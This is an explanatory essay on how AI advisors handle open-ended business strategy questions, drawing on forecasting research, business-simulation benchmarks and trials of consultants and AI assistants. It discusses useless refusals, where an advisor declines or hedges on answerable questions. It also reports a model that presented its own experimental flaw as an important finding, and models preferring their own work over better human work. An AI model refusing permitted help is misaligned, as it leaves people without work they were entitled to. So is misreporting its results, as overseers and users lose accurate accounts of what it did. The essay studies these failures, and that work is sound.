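# How AI Advisors Should Answer Strategic Questions Beyond Their Competence

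## What an open-ended strategic question asks of an advisor

An open-ended strategic question, such as "How do we win the market?", asks for a course of action without stating the goal, the options or the test of success. People have long put such questions to consultants, board members and friends in the trade, and they now also put them to AI models, meaning the large language models (LLMs) behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These questions are awkward for any advisor, human or AI, because the asker supplies few of the facts and it takes years to tell whether the answer was good. Many are also beyond the advisor's competence, which here means that the advisor cannot answer reliably because it lacks facts or skill, or because nobody could know the answer.

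A hypothetical firm sells accounting software to 600 of the 10,000 dental practices in its country. Its owner writes to an AI model, "Tell us how to win the market."

"Win" might mean supplying half the practices in the country, having more customers than any rival, making the most profit, or selling the company for a good price. These goals call for different actions. A firm that wants profit may do well to raise its prices and lose a few customers, but that would work against supplying half the country. The deadline matters just as much. To go from 600 practices to 5,000 in five years, the firm must add a net 880 a year, which is more than it has now. Over twenty years, it must add 220 a year. The right plan also depends on the firm's budget, and the owner has not said whether it can afford one more salesperson or fifty. Finally, it depends on the rivals. The firm is a small challenger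 if a single competitor supplies 7,000 practices, but if forty competitors supply 200 each, it is already the largest supplier, which is one possible meaning of winning.

The owner is not being careless. Working out what to want is a good part of what the owner needs help with.

### Ill-structured problems

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave the classic account of problems like this. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six marks of a well-structured problem:

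- There is a definite test for a solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
- The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state it might pass through.
- It can represent the moves that lead from one state to the next.
- Anything it learns along the way fits into the same representation.
- If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation captures accurately how the world responds.
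- All of this takes only a practicable amount of computing and searching.

A problem is ill structured to the extent that it lacks these marks. A sliding-tile puzzle has all six, while the dental firm's problem has hardly any. It has no test of success. Nobody can list all the possible moves, which include cutting the price, buying a rival, adding appointment booking, and doing nothing. And no model accurately predicts how dentists and competitors will respond.

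Simon thought people could make progress on such problems by dividing them into smaller ones. His main example is an architect designing a house. The client mentions some needs and a budget, and the architect discovers the other requirements during the work. The architect divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, and the structure into supports, roofing and utilities, until the task is something like choosing a heating system for a known minimum outdoor temperature. Simon called such a problem well structured in the small and ill structured in the large. Dividing a problem this way is risky because the parts interact. For the dental firm, a price cut and a promise of round-the-clock telephone support may each make sense, but together they could bankrupt it.

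Simon also insisted that his six marks of structure describe a relation between a problem and the power of its solver, so a question that looks shapeless to one advisor can be routine for a stronger one. That is a reason for optimism about AI models, and Simon was optimistic about AI. But the solvers in his examples got outside feedback as they worked. The chess player sees the opponent's reply after each move, and the robot revises its picture of a room as it moves around. An advisor who answers a strategic question once, in a chat window, gets no such feedback, and the firm itself gets only late, poor-quality feedback.

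### When experience teaches and when it misleads

*From T mazes to Labyrinths* (2012), a paper on how organisations learn, lists obstacles to learning that earlier research had identified. Chance blurs the link between what a firm does and what happens next, other firms are learning and changing at the same time, and results arrive after a delay. The paper adds that sometimes no result is visible until the firm has completed a series of actions. *Cautious Exploitation*, another study of organisational learning, points out that even a very effective way of working sometimes produces disappointing results. Suppose the dental firm cuts its price and has 700 customers a year later. The reason may be the price cut, or it may be a rival's botched software update.

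The evidence suggests that long experience does not reliably make up for this. *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* found that, in a sample of US bank mergers, acquisitions performed worse when managers believed their earlier ones had been more successful, and that this association grew stronger with experience. It was weaker where managers had systematically written down their lessons and where their experience was more varied. This is a correlation from one industry, but an experimental study points the same way. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, participants ran a simulated service firm. Longer delays drew both ordinary participants and experienced managers towards strategies with quick returns, even when those were not the best. The managers also trusted their prior beliefs more, and they did worse than the ordinary participants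 when the simulated business did not match those beliefs.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) give two conditions for trusting an expert's judgement. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition and Gary Klein had spent his admiring the intuition of fire commanders and nurses, but the two psychologists report that after several years of working together they mostly agreed, which they had not expected. The first condition is that the environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to what happens next. The second is that the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. A fire commander judging whether a floor will collapse meets both conditions. Someone picking individual stocks does not, because if public information reliably predicted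 a stock's price, the price would already reflect it.

An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often depends on how well the pieces of a story fit together, which they can do even when the evidence is weak. They also describe "fractionated expertise", where professionals are skilled at some tasks and unskilled at closely related ones without noticing where their skill ends. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, explaining dental bookkeeping flawlessly does not show that an AI model can price dental bookkeeping software.

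Business strategy falls somewhere in the middle, and the two men disagree about it. When McKinsey, the consulting firm, interviewed them about decisions such as entering a market or buying a company, Klein said that none of these involve high-validity environments but that they have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was warier, especially of problems that are nearly unique. He said executives miss whole aspects of a problem, such as what competitors might be doing. Their disagreement is about how much one strategic decision resembles the last. The dental firm has already signed up 600 practices, so signing up the next one will be similar, but it has never done anything like taking half the country.

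Kahneman and Klein cite one finding that favours machines, from a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared expert judgement with statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the remaining 65 showed no difference. A formula can pick up weak cues and apply them consistently, which people find hard. But building one requires a measurable outcome and a body of similar cases, and a goal like "win the market" provides neither until somebody has done a good deal of work on the question.

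### Missing facts, missing skill and outcomes nobody could know

An advisor can fall short of a question for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Some facts an advisor needs are missing from the conversation, such as how many of the dental firm's 600 customers leave each year. If 5% leave, the firm must find 30 new practices a year to stay the same size. If 25% leave, it must find 150, and it should probably fix whatever is driving them away before it tries to expand. An advisor can't deduce this number, however intelligent it is, but the owner could look it up in the firm's billing records this afternoon.

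Sometimes an advisor has the facts it needs but lacks the skill to do enough with them. Suppose the owner uploads five years of billing records, covering several price changes, and asks how many practices would leave after a 15% rise. A good pricing analyst could produce a useful estimate. A weaker advisor would fail to separate the effect of the price changes from everything else that happened in those years. This lack of skill shrinks as models improve, as Simon's view of structure would suggest, so a list of things that AI advisors cannot do goes out of date quickly. It has already shrunk a good deal. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) found that several AI models ranked crowdfunding projects by their eventual success better than experienced managers did.

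A strategic question may also depend on outcomes that nobody could know, such as whether a large software company will buy the firm's main rival within four years. The people who would make that decision may not have thought of it yet. Kahneman and Klein use the term zero-validity environment for settings where outcomes are effectively unpredictable, and they include long-term political forecasts. They ask the reader to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The century would have been very different, but no one can say how. Better models will not remove this uncertainty, but an advisor can still say how often such events happen and suggest a plan that does not depend on the answer.

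These categories are not perfectly distinct. A rival's plan to halve its price next spring is a fact known to the rival's managers, but the dental firm has practically no way to find it out. Sorting questions this way is still useful. An advisor who treats an unknowable outcome as a missing fact will send the owner to do research that cannot succeed, and one who makes the opposite mistake will leave a question unanswered when a quick look at the accounts would settle it.

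### Confident plans and useless refusals

The more tempting failure is to give a confident plan without grounds. The model replies that the firm should cut its price by 20%, hire eight salespeople and expect 3,000 customers within three years. The plan is tidy, but the model made up every number in it. If the plan fails, the firm loses money and its employees may lose their jobs, while the advisor bears none of the loss. The advisor may never even be blamed, because the results take a long time to appear and depend on much besides the plan.

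The people best placed to act on such a plan may also be the most ready to believe it. Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, reports that in a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of employees. Executives' use of AI is widespread but so far fairly light. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that more than two thirds regularly use AI, for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

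A useless refusal means declining, or qualifying everything, when the advisor could have answered part of the question. For example, the model replies that strategy depends on many factors and that the owner should consult a professional. AI developers' own behaviour guides warn against this, even though it looks safe. It hurts people who have no professional to consult. A large company can ask its strategy department instead, but OpenAI notes that the founder of a young business may be its marketing, finance and legal departments all at once. OpenAI has an interest in saying this because it sells a tool that fills the gap, but the observation is hardly controversial. The refusal also withholds help that needs no special knowledge. For example, the advisor could have used just the two numbers the owner already had to work out that reaching half the market in five years means adding 880 practices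 a year.

### How to score stated probabilities

An advisor can say how likely things are instead of making up a plan or giving no answer. Readers need a few forecasting terms to judge such answers.

*Calibration* is how closely an advisor's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated advisor gives 80% to each of many claims, about 80% of them turn out to be true. *Ranking ability* is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not, even if the probabilities themselves are too high or too low. A *base rate* is how often something happens across similar cases, such as the share of small software firms that double their customers within three years.

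The *Brier score* of a set of forecasts is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version added the squares for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2. The version here runs from 0 to 1 and gives half his figures.

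Suppose an advisor makes ten claims about the dental firm, such as "at least 40 new practices will sign up by June", and gives each an 80% probability. Five come true. Each true claim contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each false one 0.8² = 0.64, so the average is 0.34. Someone who knew nothing about dentists or software and said 50% every time would have gotten a better score of 0.25.

That person is perfectly calibrated in this example, since half the claims came true, but doesn't help anyone choose between them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that an AI model that attaches its overall success rate to every answer has no calibration error but gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence score. A better advisor might give 80% to five of the ten claims, four of which come true, and 20% to the other five, one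 of which comes true. This advisor is calibrated, ranks the claims usefully, and scores 0.16.

Ranking ability can also exist without calibration. In 85 real forecasts that Brier reported, rain fell about 7% of the time when the forecast probability was below 20%, and half the time when it was 80% or more. The order was right, but the high probabilities were much too high, so he advised adjusting the scale. According to a forecast-verification guide from the WMO, the United Nations weather agency, a biased forecast may still separate events from non-events well, and calibration may then improve it. Adjustment can't fix a lack of ranking ability, because it can't turn ten identical numbers into a ranking.

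Brier recommended that a forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another state the base rate. The stated rate need not be exact. In his example, it rained on three days out of ten. A forecaster who says 30% every day scores 0.21 on the scale used here, and one who says 20% scores 0.22.

Scores from different sets of claims are hard to compare. The WMO guide warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any skill, and an advisor could score almost perfectly by giving 1% to each of ten absurd events. Ten claims are also a very small sample. If each claim had an 80% chance and they were independent, five or fewer would still come true about one time in thirty. Claims about a single firm are not independent, because one bad year for dentists could make half of them false together.

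## How well AI models do at strategy when results can be checked

Researchers have found ways to score strategic judgement without waiting years for results. Some ask models to predict the fate of real ventures whose results arrive within weeks. Others put models in charge of simulated companies. Models have done very well at predicting how ventures turn out, but much less well at running the simulated companies.

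### Ranking thirty ventures

In autumn 2025, Csaszar and colleagues tested how well AI models could predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money. The projects were then raising funds on Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance to get a product made, and each had a goal of at least $10,000. All had launched after every model's training data ended, so no model could have learned the results in training.

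Nineteen models compared the 30 projects two at a time. Each model compared all 435 pairs twice, once in each order in case the order swayed its answer, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. In each comparison, the model wrote an analysis of about 300 words and then had to pick a winner. Its ranking came from counting each project's wins.

The researchers recruited 346 managers online, paid them $7.50 each, and gave them the same comparisons. Each manager judged only three pairs, so the managers' ranking combines all their judgments. Three investors with MBA training also ranked all 30 projects. They worked from paper copies, on camera, without AI or search engines.

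The people and the competing models did not see the live campaign pages, which show the money raised so far. They read summaries of about 500 words that left out the project's name, the money raised, the number of backers and the comments. GPT-5 wrote these summaries from printouts of the full pages. It was instructed to leave out those figures, but it might still have described campaigns that were going well slightly more warmly. Any such bias probably explains little of the gap between models and people, since the people read the same summaries and the winning model came from Google, not from GPT-5's developer, OpenAI. Three campaigns closed during the three days of judging, so for those the evaluators were guessing a hidden number more than making a forecast.

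The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the real one exactly and 0 when the two are unrelated.

| Evaluator | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

(The paper's introduction gives the best investor about 60% of pairs, but 67% fits better with a correlation of 0.45.)

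The differences are large, but the sample is small. With 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be luck, so the results of the managers and the weakest investor can't be distinguished from guessing. The best model's lead over the managers is unlikely to be luck, but its lead over the best investor is less certain, with a p-value of 0.063, just short of the usual standard of 0.05. Not every leading model did well, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom of the models. In a second round with 26 new projects and no human evaluators, the correlations were somewhat lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models again ranked among the best.

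Some of the models' advantage may have come from knowing which kinds of product raise more money through crowdfunding. The eight projects that raised the most were all physical products, such as a modular vacuum cleaner and a robot carpet cleaner. Of the 17 apps, websites and software packages, 11 raised less than $1,000. Ranking every physical product above every piece of software, with ties within each group, would have given a rank correlation of about 0.63, which is better than any of the people scored and not far behind the best model. Such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results, so the comparison isn't fair. But a model trained on a great deal of writing about crowdfunding may well know that gadgets outsell apps there, which a manager who has never backed a project may not know.

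Knowledge like this is worth having in an advisor. It is the base rate from the previous section in another form.

An investor would care more about finding the biggest winners than about ranking every project correctly, and the managers did much better on that measure. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the true top five, about the same as the good models' picks. The best investor's five raised 50%. Csaszar and colleagues cite only the 50% when they compare models with people on this measure, which understates how well the managers did. The measure is crude, though. Two projects raised 78% of the top five's money, so the result mostly depends on whether an evaluator picked those two.

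Averaging the best model's ranking with the best investor's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. Csaszar and colleagues call this an augmentation trap. They warn that a human check can make an AI's decisions worse when the AI is already much better at a well-defined task, even though people assume the check will help. They limit this warning to tasks like those they studied.

The tournament supports a fairly narrow use of AI models for the dental firm. If the owner had ten product ideas, all written up in the same way, a model's view of which would attract the most buyers would deserve some weight. But the owner has no such list. Most of the work in answering "Tell us how to win the market" is inventing the options, describing them and deciding what counts as success, and other people had already done this for the tournament's 30 projects.

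The evaluators' choices also had no effect on the result, whereas a price cut by the dental firm might lead a rival to cut its prices too. The tournament tested ranking ability but not calibration, since nobody had to attach a probability to a pick.

### Running a simulated company

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts models in charge of a simulated business quite like the dental firm. It is a startup that sells software subscriptions and begins with $1 million and no customers. For 500 simulated days, the model sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and negotiates with large customers. Its goal is to finish with as much cash as possible.

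The simulation reproduces several things that make real strategy hard to learn. It hides how satisfied customers are and what they would pay, so the model has to infer both from sales records, cancellations and complaints on social media. Spending takes effect at once, but its benefits may take weeks to appear. Competitors also respond, since customers come to expect more as the product improves. Removing the competitor made the task much easier.

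Each of the 16 models had three attempts, and only 3 models ever finished with more money than they started with. Claude Fable 5 ended its best attempt with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. But GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two attempts, both around day 190, and the two Claude models each went bankrupt once.

A simple program with no language model outperformed all the models, finishing with $15.8 million. It kept its prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted its computing capacity to recent use. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers had tried many versions of the program in the simulator and kept the best, while the models had no practice runs. It still shows that the models gained less from constant analysis and adjustment than they would have from a well-chosen fixed plan. Both the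 program and the models fell far short of the $2.2 billion that Chen and colleagues very roughly estimate a perfect player could have made.

The better models were good at some parts of the job. They put more of their advertising money into the channels that worked and forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular groups of customers, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20. None of Grok's attempts lasted more than 59 days.

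The score counts only cash on the final day. In their best attempts, two of the three successful models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, built up a large customer base, collected the money and let the number of customers fall to zero well before the end. This was sensible under the rules, but an owner who had asked to win the market might be unhappy to end up with $11 million and no customers.

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models run a simulated trading business. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, and the simulation uses real products and supplier offers from the company's wholesale site. A model starts with $80,000, buys goods from suppliers and sells them to businesses in several countries, while dealing with tariffs, permits, shipping delays and rival sellers. Fifteen models had ten attempts each.

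The models lost money in 51% of the attempts, and only four never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest mean result, $188,488, and MiniMax M2.5 had the lowest, $20,856. A trading program designed by experts made $436,195, more than twice the best model's mean. It estimated demand and profit for each product and route, updated the estimates as sales came in, and used them to set prices, advertising and new orders together.

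The program had only the information that the models could see. Pan and colleagues found that the public signals in the simulation were enough to reconstruct the hidden ranking of market opportunities almost perfectly, so the models mainly lacked skill rather than information. The dental firm faces a harder problem because it may not be able to get the facts it needs, however much it spends. The people who built the market also built the winning program, though, and their knowledge of how such a market works must have helped.

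Some of the losses came from models failing to act on correct analysis. In one attempt, MiniMax M2.5 noted that delivery costs differed between countries, then charged the same price everywhere and lost money on 98 of its 142 orders. Qwen 3.7 Max, by contrast, hardly traded and used only 22% of its starting money. But some models recovered well from their mistakes. By day 19 of one attempt, GPT-5.5 had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock, some of which was barely selling. It sold off the slow stock, stopped advertising, passed shipping and tariff costs on to buyers and kept the business going.

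Models that were good at one part of the business were not always good at running the whole. Claude Opus 4.8 turned 84% of customer enquiries into sales, the highest share of any model, but its overall results were weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the most money despite converting only 57%. This looks much like the fractionated expertise that Kahneman and Klein described in human professionals. An owner can therefore learn little about the quality of a model's business plan from how well it answers customers.

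Both simulations compare the models with programs, so neither shows that people would do better. Models have beaten human decision-makers in simpler business simulations with well-defined payoffs, according to a study by Ryan Allen and Rory McDonald that Csaszar and colleagues cite.

The results are also becoming outdated quickly. Claude Opus 4.7 ended its best attempt at the software startup with about $71,000. Its successor, Opus 4.8, made $2.4 million, and Fable 5 made five times that. Neither test included Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading models of late 2026. One of them could plausibly beat the simple program.

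### How bold to be

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a second benchmark also named CEO-Bench. It tests only decisions about how much money a company should move between its divisions. The model reads the company's accounts, its past decisions, and conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, and must then produce a plan with exact amounts.

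Five fairly small models each tackled 13 scenarios once. Only 5 of the 65 plans were invalid because they broke the rules of the task, which included caps on how much the models could move. The models had more trouble judging how large a move to make. Under a fixed set of scoring rules, 21 plans were too timid for the company's situation, and boldness was every model's lowest-scoring part of the test.

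In one scenario, a company has a division in a fast-growing market but also has heavy debts and only eight months of cash. The head of marketing wants to move 20–25% of the money into the growing division. The head of finance warns that a large shift could alarm the lenders, and the head of technology says the division can't absorb more than six percentage points until it has better infrastructure. Claude 3.5 Haiku largely followed marketing and moved 21%, which earned it the lowest score. The two best-scoring models moved 12% and 14%.

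The other two moved 6% and 7% and lost points for excessive caution. That penalty is debatable, because they roughly followed the head of technology's advice. Dai and colleagues defend their emphasis on boldness by citing McKinsey research in which companies that moved more of their capital between divisions created more value over time, but that correlation is weak evidence about what a company with eight months of cash should do. The benchmark also has no human score for comparison. It is decent evidence that small models can write a valid plan, but weaker evidence that they are too cautious.

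Results from the simulated companies suggest that weaker models commit either too little or too much. Qwen 3.7 Max left most of its money idle in Business Arena, while four of the models running the software startup ran out of cash in every attempt. An AI that advises the dental firm to hire eight salespeople could therefore be right that the firm needs salespeople but badly wrong about how many.

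### Judgement in open-ended work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has tested the newest models on real tasks from its staff's jobs, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round, which used six models and 11 tasks. Both met 65% of the requirements on average, but a colleague would have had to send back their work on every task.

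The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment to measure other AI models' abilities. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An advisor that makes the same kind of mistake might tell the dental firm that practices in the north don't want its software, when the firm has never advertised there.

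A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of general ability. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is worrying in an advisor because people often try to improve an AI's plan by asking the AI to review it.

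None of these tasks was business strategy, and a research organisation's standards differ from a dental software firm's. But strategy also involves deciding what to look at and noticing when a surprising result is a mistake.

In the same period, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models went in six months from struggling with Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy video game, to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic level. A game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, two of the marks Simon listed of a well-structured problem.

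### Can a model form a new theory of a business?

Some strategy scholars think that tests of prediction don't measure what matters in strategy. Csaszar and colleagues treat *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), by Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, as a leading statement of this sceptical view. Felin and Holweg argue that a good strategy depends on a new causal theory, meaning an idea about what would happen if the firm did something nobody has tried, so the data that would support it don't exist yet. In their view, a model trained on past text can recombine what people have written but can't originate a theory that changes which facts matter.

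Suppose the dental firm's owner comes to believe that dentists don't much care about accounting software but would switch to any supplier that got insurers to pay them sooner. The owner concludes that the firm should give its software away and charge for faster payment. If no firm has ever offered this, no sales records can show whether it would work, so the owner would have to try it with a few practices. Sceptics of AI strategy say that people, unlike models, come up with ideas like this.

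Csaszar and colleagues reply that the Kickstarter projects were new too. No model had seen them in training, and their success depended on what buyers would do, yet the best models ranked them far better than experienced people did. They also found that models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert-level questions, tended to do better in the tournament, while scores on a test of broad knowledge had no clear link to performance. They take this as a sign that the models were reasoning, not just recalling facts. But they grant that they have not refuted the sceptics, because picking winners on Kickstarter may not require any new theory.

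The reply refutes the claim that a model trained on the past cannot judge anything new. I don't think it proves much more than that, because an old pattern can predict the sales of a new product, as the gap between gadgets and apps shows. The link with the exam scores is also weak evidence, since it comes from one set of 30 projects and 19 models, many of them closely related.

The objection has weaknesses too. Its claim about what models can't do is based on how developers train them, not on tests of the strategies they produce. People also learn mostly from what others have said and done, yet some still have new ideas. The stronger models in the software startup worked out which advertising channels suited which customers and acted on what they found, even though the market was invented and no text had described its hidden numbers. This falls far short of a new theory of an industry, but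 it is a start on the same kind of work. We can also easily overrate people if we remember the founders whose strange theories were right and forget the many whose theories were wrong. A fair test would be to collect theories from founders and models in advance and count the failures of both.

How much this matters to the dental firm depends on what the owner wants. Keeping more of its customers and signing up similar practices takes competent, ordinary work. To take half the country from established rivals, the firm might well need a new theory. An AI model could suggest candidates, but the firm can only find out whether any theory is true by trying it.

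### What models do well, unevenly and badly

This list is roughly accurate as of late 2026. The entries about running a company are the most likely to be out of date because newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Choosing a goal is not on the list because all the business tests supplied one.

Models do these things well:

- ranking options that somebody else has already described, when the result depends on how a large number of buyers respond
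- writing a plan that respects stated limits, such as a budget or a cap on spending
- clearly defined analysis, such as forecasting next month's cash from sales records (the best models only)
- playing a strategy game with fixed rules

They do these unevenly:

- running a simulated company towards a stated goal, where the same model may make millions in one attempt and go bankrupt in the next
- acting on their own correct analysis
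- noticing a mistake and recovering from it
- deciding how much money to commit

They do these badly:

- telling an important finding from a flaw in their own method
- getting beyond existing ideas and their first attempt
- recognising when somebody else's work is better than theirs

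## What happens when businesses follow advice from consultants and from AI

Good advice only helps a firm if somebody there understands it, picks out the parts that suit the business and carries them out. The crowdfunding tournament and the simulated companies didn't test any of these steps. Economists have studied the whole process with randomised trials, which offer advice to a randomly chosen group of businesses and not to others. Later differences between the groups are then probably due to the advice. The best-known trials tested human consultants, who usually stayed with a firm for months.

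### Months of help from consultants

In 2008 an international consulting firm began working with 17 large textile companies near Mumbai, free of charge to the companies, which had about 270 employees on average. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial and a return visit in 2017. The consultants spent a month studying how managers ran each plant in the trial, then gave them a detailed analysis and a set of recommendations. At 11 of the companies, chosen at random, they stayed another four months to help put the recommendations into practice. These covered 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as recording quality defects by type and servicing looms before they break down.

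The companies that got this extra help produced 9.4% more than the others, and their productivity rose by about 17%. Their profit rose by an estimated $325,000 per plant per year. According to J-PAL's summary, *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, each plant got about 15 days of consultants' time for the diagnosis, then about 15 days a month during the four months of help. Innovation Growth Lab gives the cost as $75,000 per plant at a reduced rate. The full price would have been around $250,000.

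The comparison plants are more relevant to AI advice because they got the diagnosis and the recommendations but no help in carrying them out. Their use of the 38 practices rose by 12 percentage points, against 38 points in the plants that got help. Recommendations alone therefore achieved about a third as much change, and they were based on a month of study inside the plant, whereas an AI model asked "Tell us how to win the market" has only that sentence to go on. The recommendations did have some effect, since more than 100 other plants in the area did not change their practices at all. But the trial can't show whether that smaller change improved performance, because every plant whose output the researchers compared had received the diagnosis.

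When the researchers returned in 2017, the plants that had received help had lost about 40% of their improvement, and the comparison plants had lost about two thirds of theirs. Practices often lapsed when a new plant manager arrived or the directors got busy with something else. Bloom and colleagues still estimate that output per worker was about 35% higher in the companies that had received help. They inferred this from the number of looms per worker. With only 17 companies, chance could have affected any of these numbers considerably.

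The Indian consultants also had an easier question to answer than the dental firm's. They recommended well-understood ways to run a factory, and nobody asked them which market to enter or what to charge.

Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018), in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, studied 432 firms in the Mexican state of Puebla that had applied for subsidised consulting and had about 14 employees on average. A lottery picked 150 firms that could each have a local consultant for four hours a week for a year. The consultant's job was to work out what was stopping the firm from growing, suggest solutions and help carry them out. This cost $11,856 per firm, of which the firms paid between 10% and 30%. Only 80 of the 150 took up the offer. Most of the others said they could no longer afford the subsidised fee.

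Many of these owners had the same difficulty as the owner of the dental firm. The consultants said that the firms had no clear goals and focused only on day-to-day operations. In eight firms that the researchers studied closely, six owners worked with their consultant on a statement of the firm's purpose and direction, while only one worked on pricing. Bruhn and colleagues think that setting goals and planning how to reach them explains part of the firms' later growth, which would mean that some of the most valuable consulting helped owners work out what question they needed to answer.

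The growth was large but uncertain. After a year, productivity had improved, but the gain in profits disappeared under some statistical methods. Over the following years, the group offered consulting had 57% more employees and a 72% higher wage bill, according to social security records. Those records cover only a little over half of the firms, and the range of plausible effects is wide. The group also includes firms that turned the offer down, so the effect on those that accepted would have to be even larger, which is a lot to expect from four hours of consulting a week.

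Human advice can also fail. Bruhn and colleagues cite a trial in Ghana in which one-to-one consulting for very small businesses had a negative effect at first and no effect in the long run. Classroom courses for small businesses have generally improved owners' bookkeeping more than their profits.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Few small firms can pay $11,856 for a consultant. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, tested whether an AI adviser costing a few dollars per business could help instead. The researchers recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The owners ran clothing shops, food businesses, farms, internet cafés and other businesses. A typical owner was 26, had been to college and had been in business for about a year. Most made between $15 and $340 a month in profit.

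The researchers randomly chose 322 of the owners to get unlimited use of a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. The other 318 got links to written business guides, which served as a placebo because earlier research had found that owners rarely read such guides. Only one owner in the trial mentioned the guides when describing changes to the business.

The researchers spent months on the assistant's instructions. The assistant was supposed to find out about the owner's business, then offer three to five easy strategies suited to it, avoiding anything costly or high-tech, and explain the benefits of each and how to carry it out. The owner could then type a number to learn more about one. The instructions did not require the assistant to explain a strategy's drawbacks, say which businesses the strategy would not suit, or recommend one strategy over the others.

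The researchers warned the owners beforehand that the advice might be wrong or unhelpful and encouraged them to think carefully about which parts to follow. They also showed the owners how to include specific details in their questions. For example, a farmer who wanted to make more money should mention having a two-acre plot, growing sugarcane and facing a drought.

Over the next two months or so, the researchers asked both groups four times about their revenue and profits. On average, the AI made no detectable difference. An early draft of the paper put the best estimate at a gain of 3% to 4%, roughly a third of what in-person training typically achieves, but the trial was too small to distinguish a gain of that size from zero. It was large enough to rule out improvements as big as those AI had produced in experiments on office writing.

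The average also combined different results for weaker and stronger businesses, which the researchers had planned in advance to compare. Among businesses in the weaker half before the trial, owners with the AI did nearly 10% worse than those without it. In the stronger half, Otis and colleagues write in the published paper, owners with the AI may have benefited by over 15%. The harm is better established than the benefit. After a correction for testing several things at once, a difference as large as the loss would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and one as large as the gain about 9%.

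The owners reported the figures themselves, and the figures cover a short period, so a change that costs money in September might pay off by the following spring without the trial recording it. The trial also took place when GPT-4 was the best model available. Today's far stronger models would probably give better advice, but we can't tell from the trial how much of the harm would go away.

### Why the weaker businesses did worse

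In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues suggested that the weaker owners had asked harder questions, but they later changed their minds. They had scored each question by whether its wording was closer to a description of a business in dire trouble or of one with few problems. Near the troubled end was a question from a shop owner facing bankruptcy because demand had collapsed. Near the other end was one from the owner of a salon and barber shop who wanted to expand because customers had started asking for massages. No advisor can do much for a shop that nobody wants to buy from, and following costly advice might make things worse. But the evidence that weaker and stronger owners asked different kinds of questions was weak.

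In a later version, Otis and colleagues trained a program to predict from an owner's messages whether the business belonged to the weaker or the stronger half. It was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, and it did no better with the assistant's replies. The researchers concluded that both groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, so they proposed that the groups differed in how they used it. The published paper keeps this explanation.

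| | Weaker half | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Average messages sent to the assistant | 19 | 16 |
| Typical (median) number of suggestions received | 15 | 15 |
| Effect of the AI on revenue and profit | nearly 10% lower | possibly over 15% higher |
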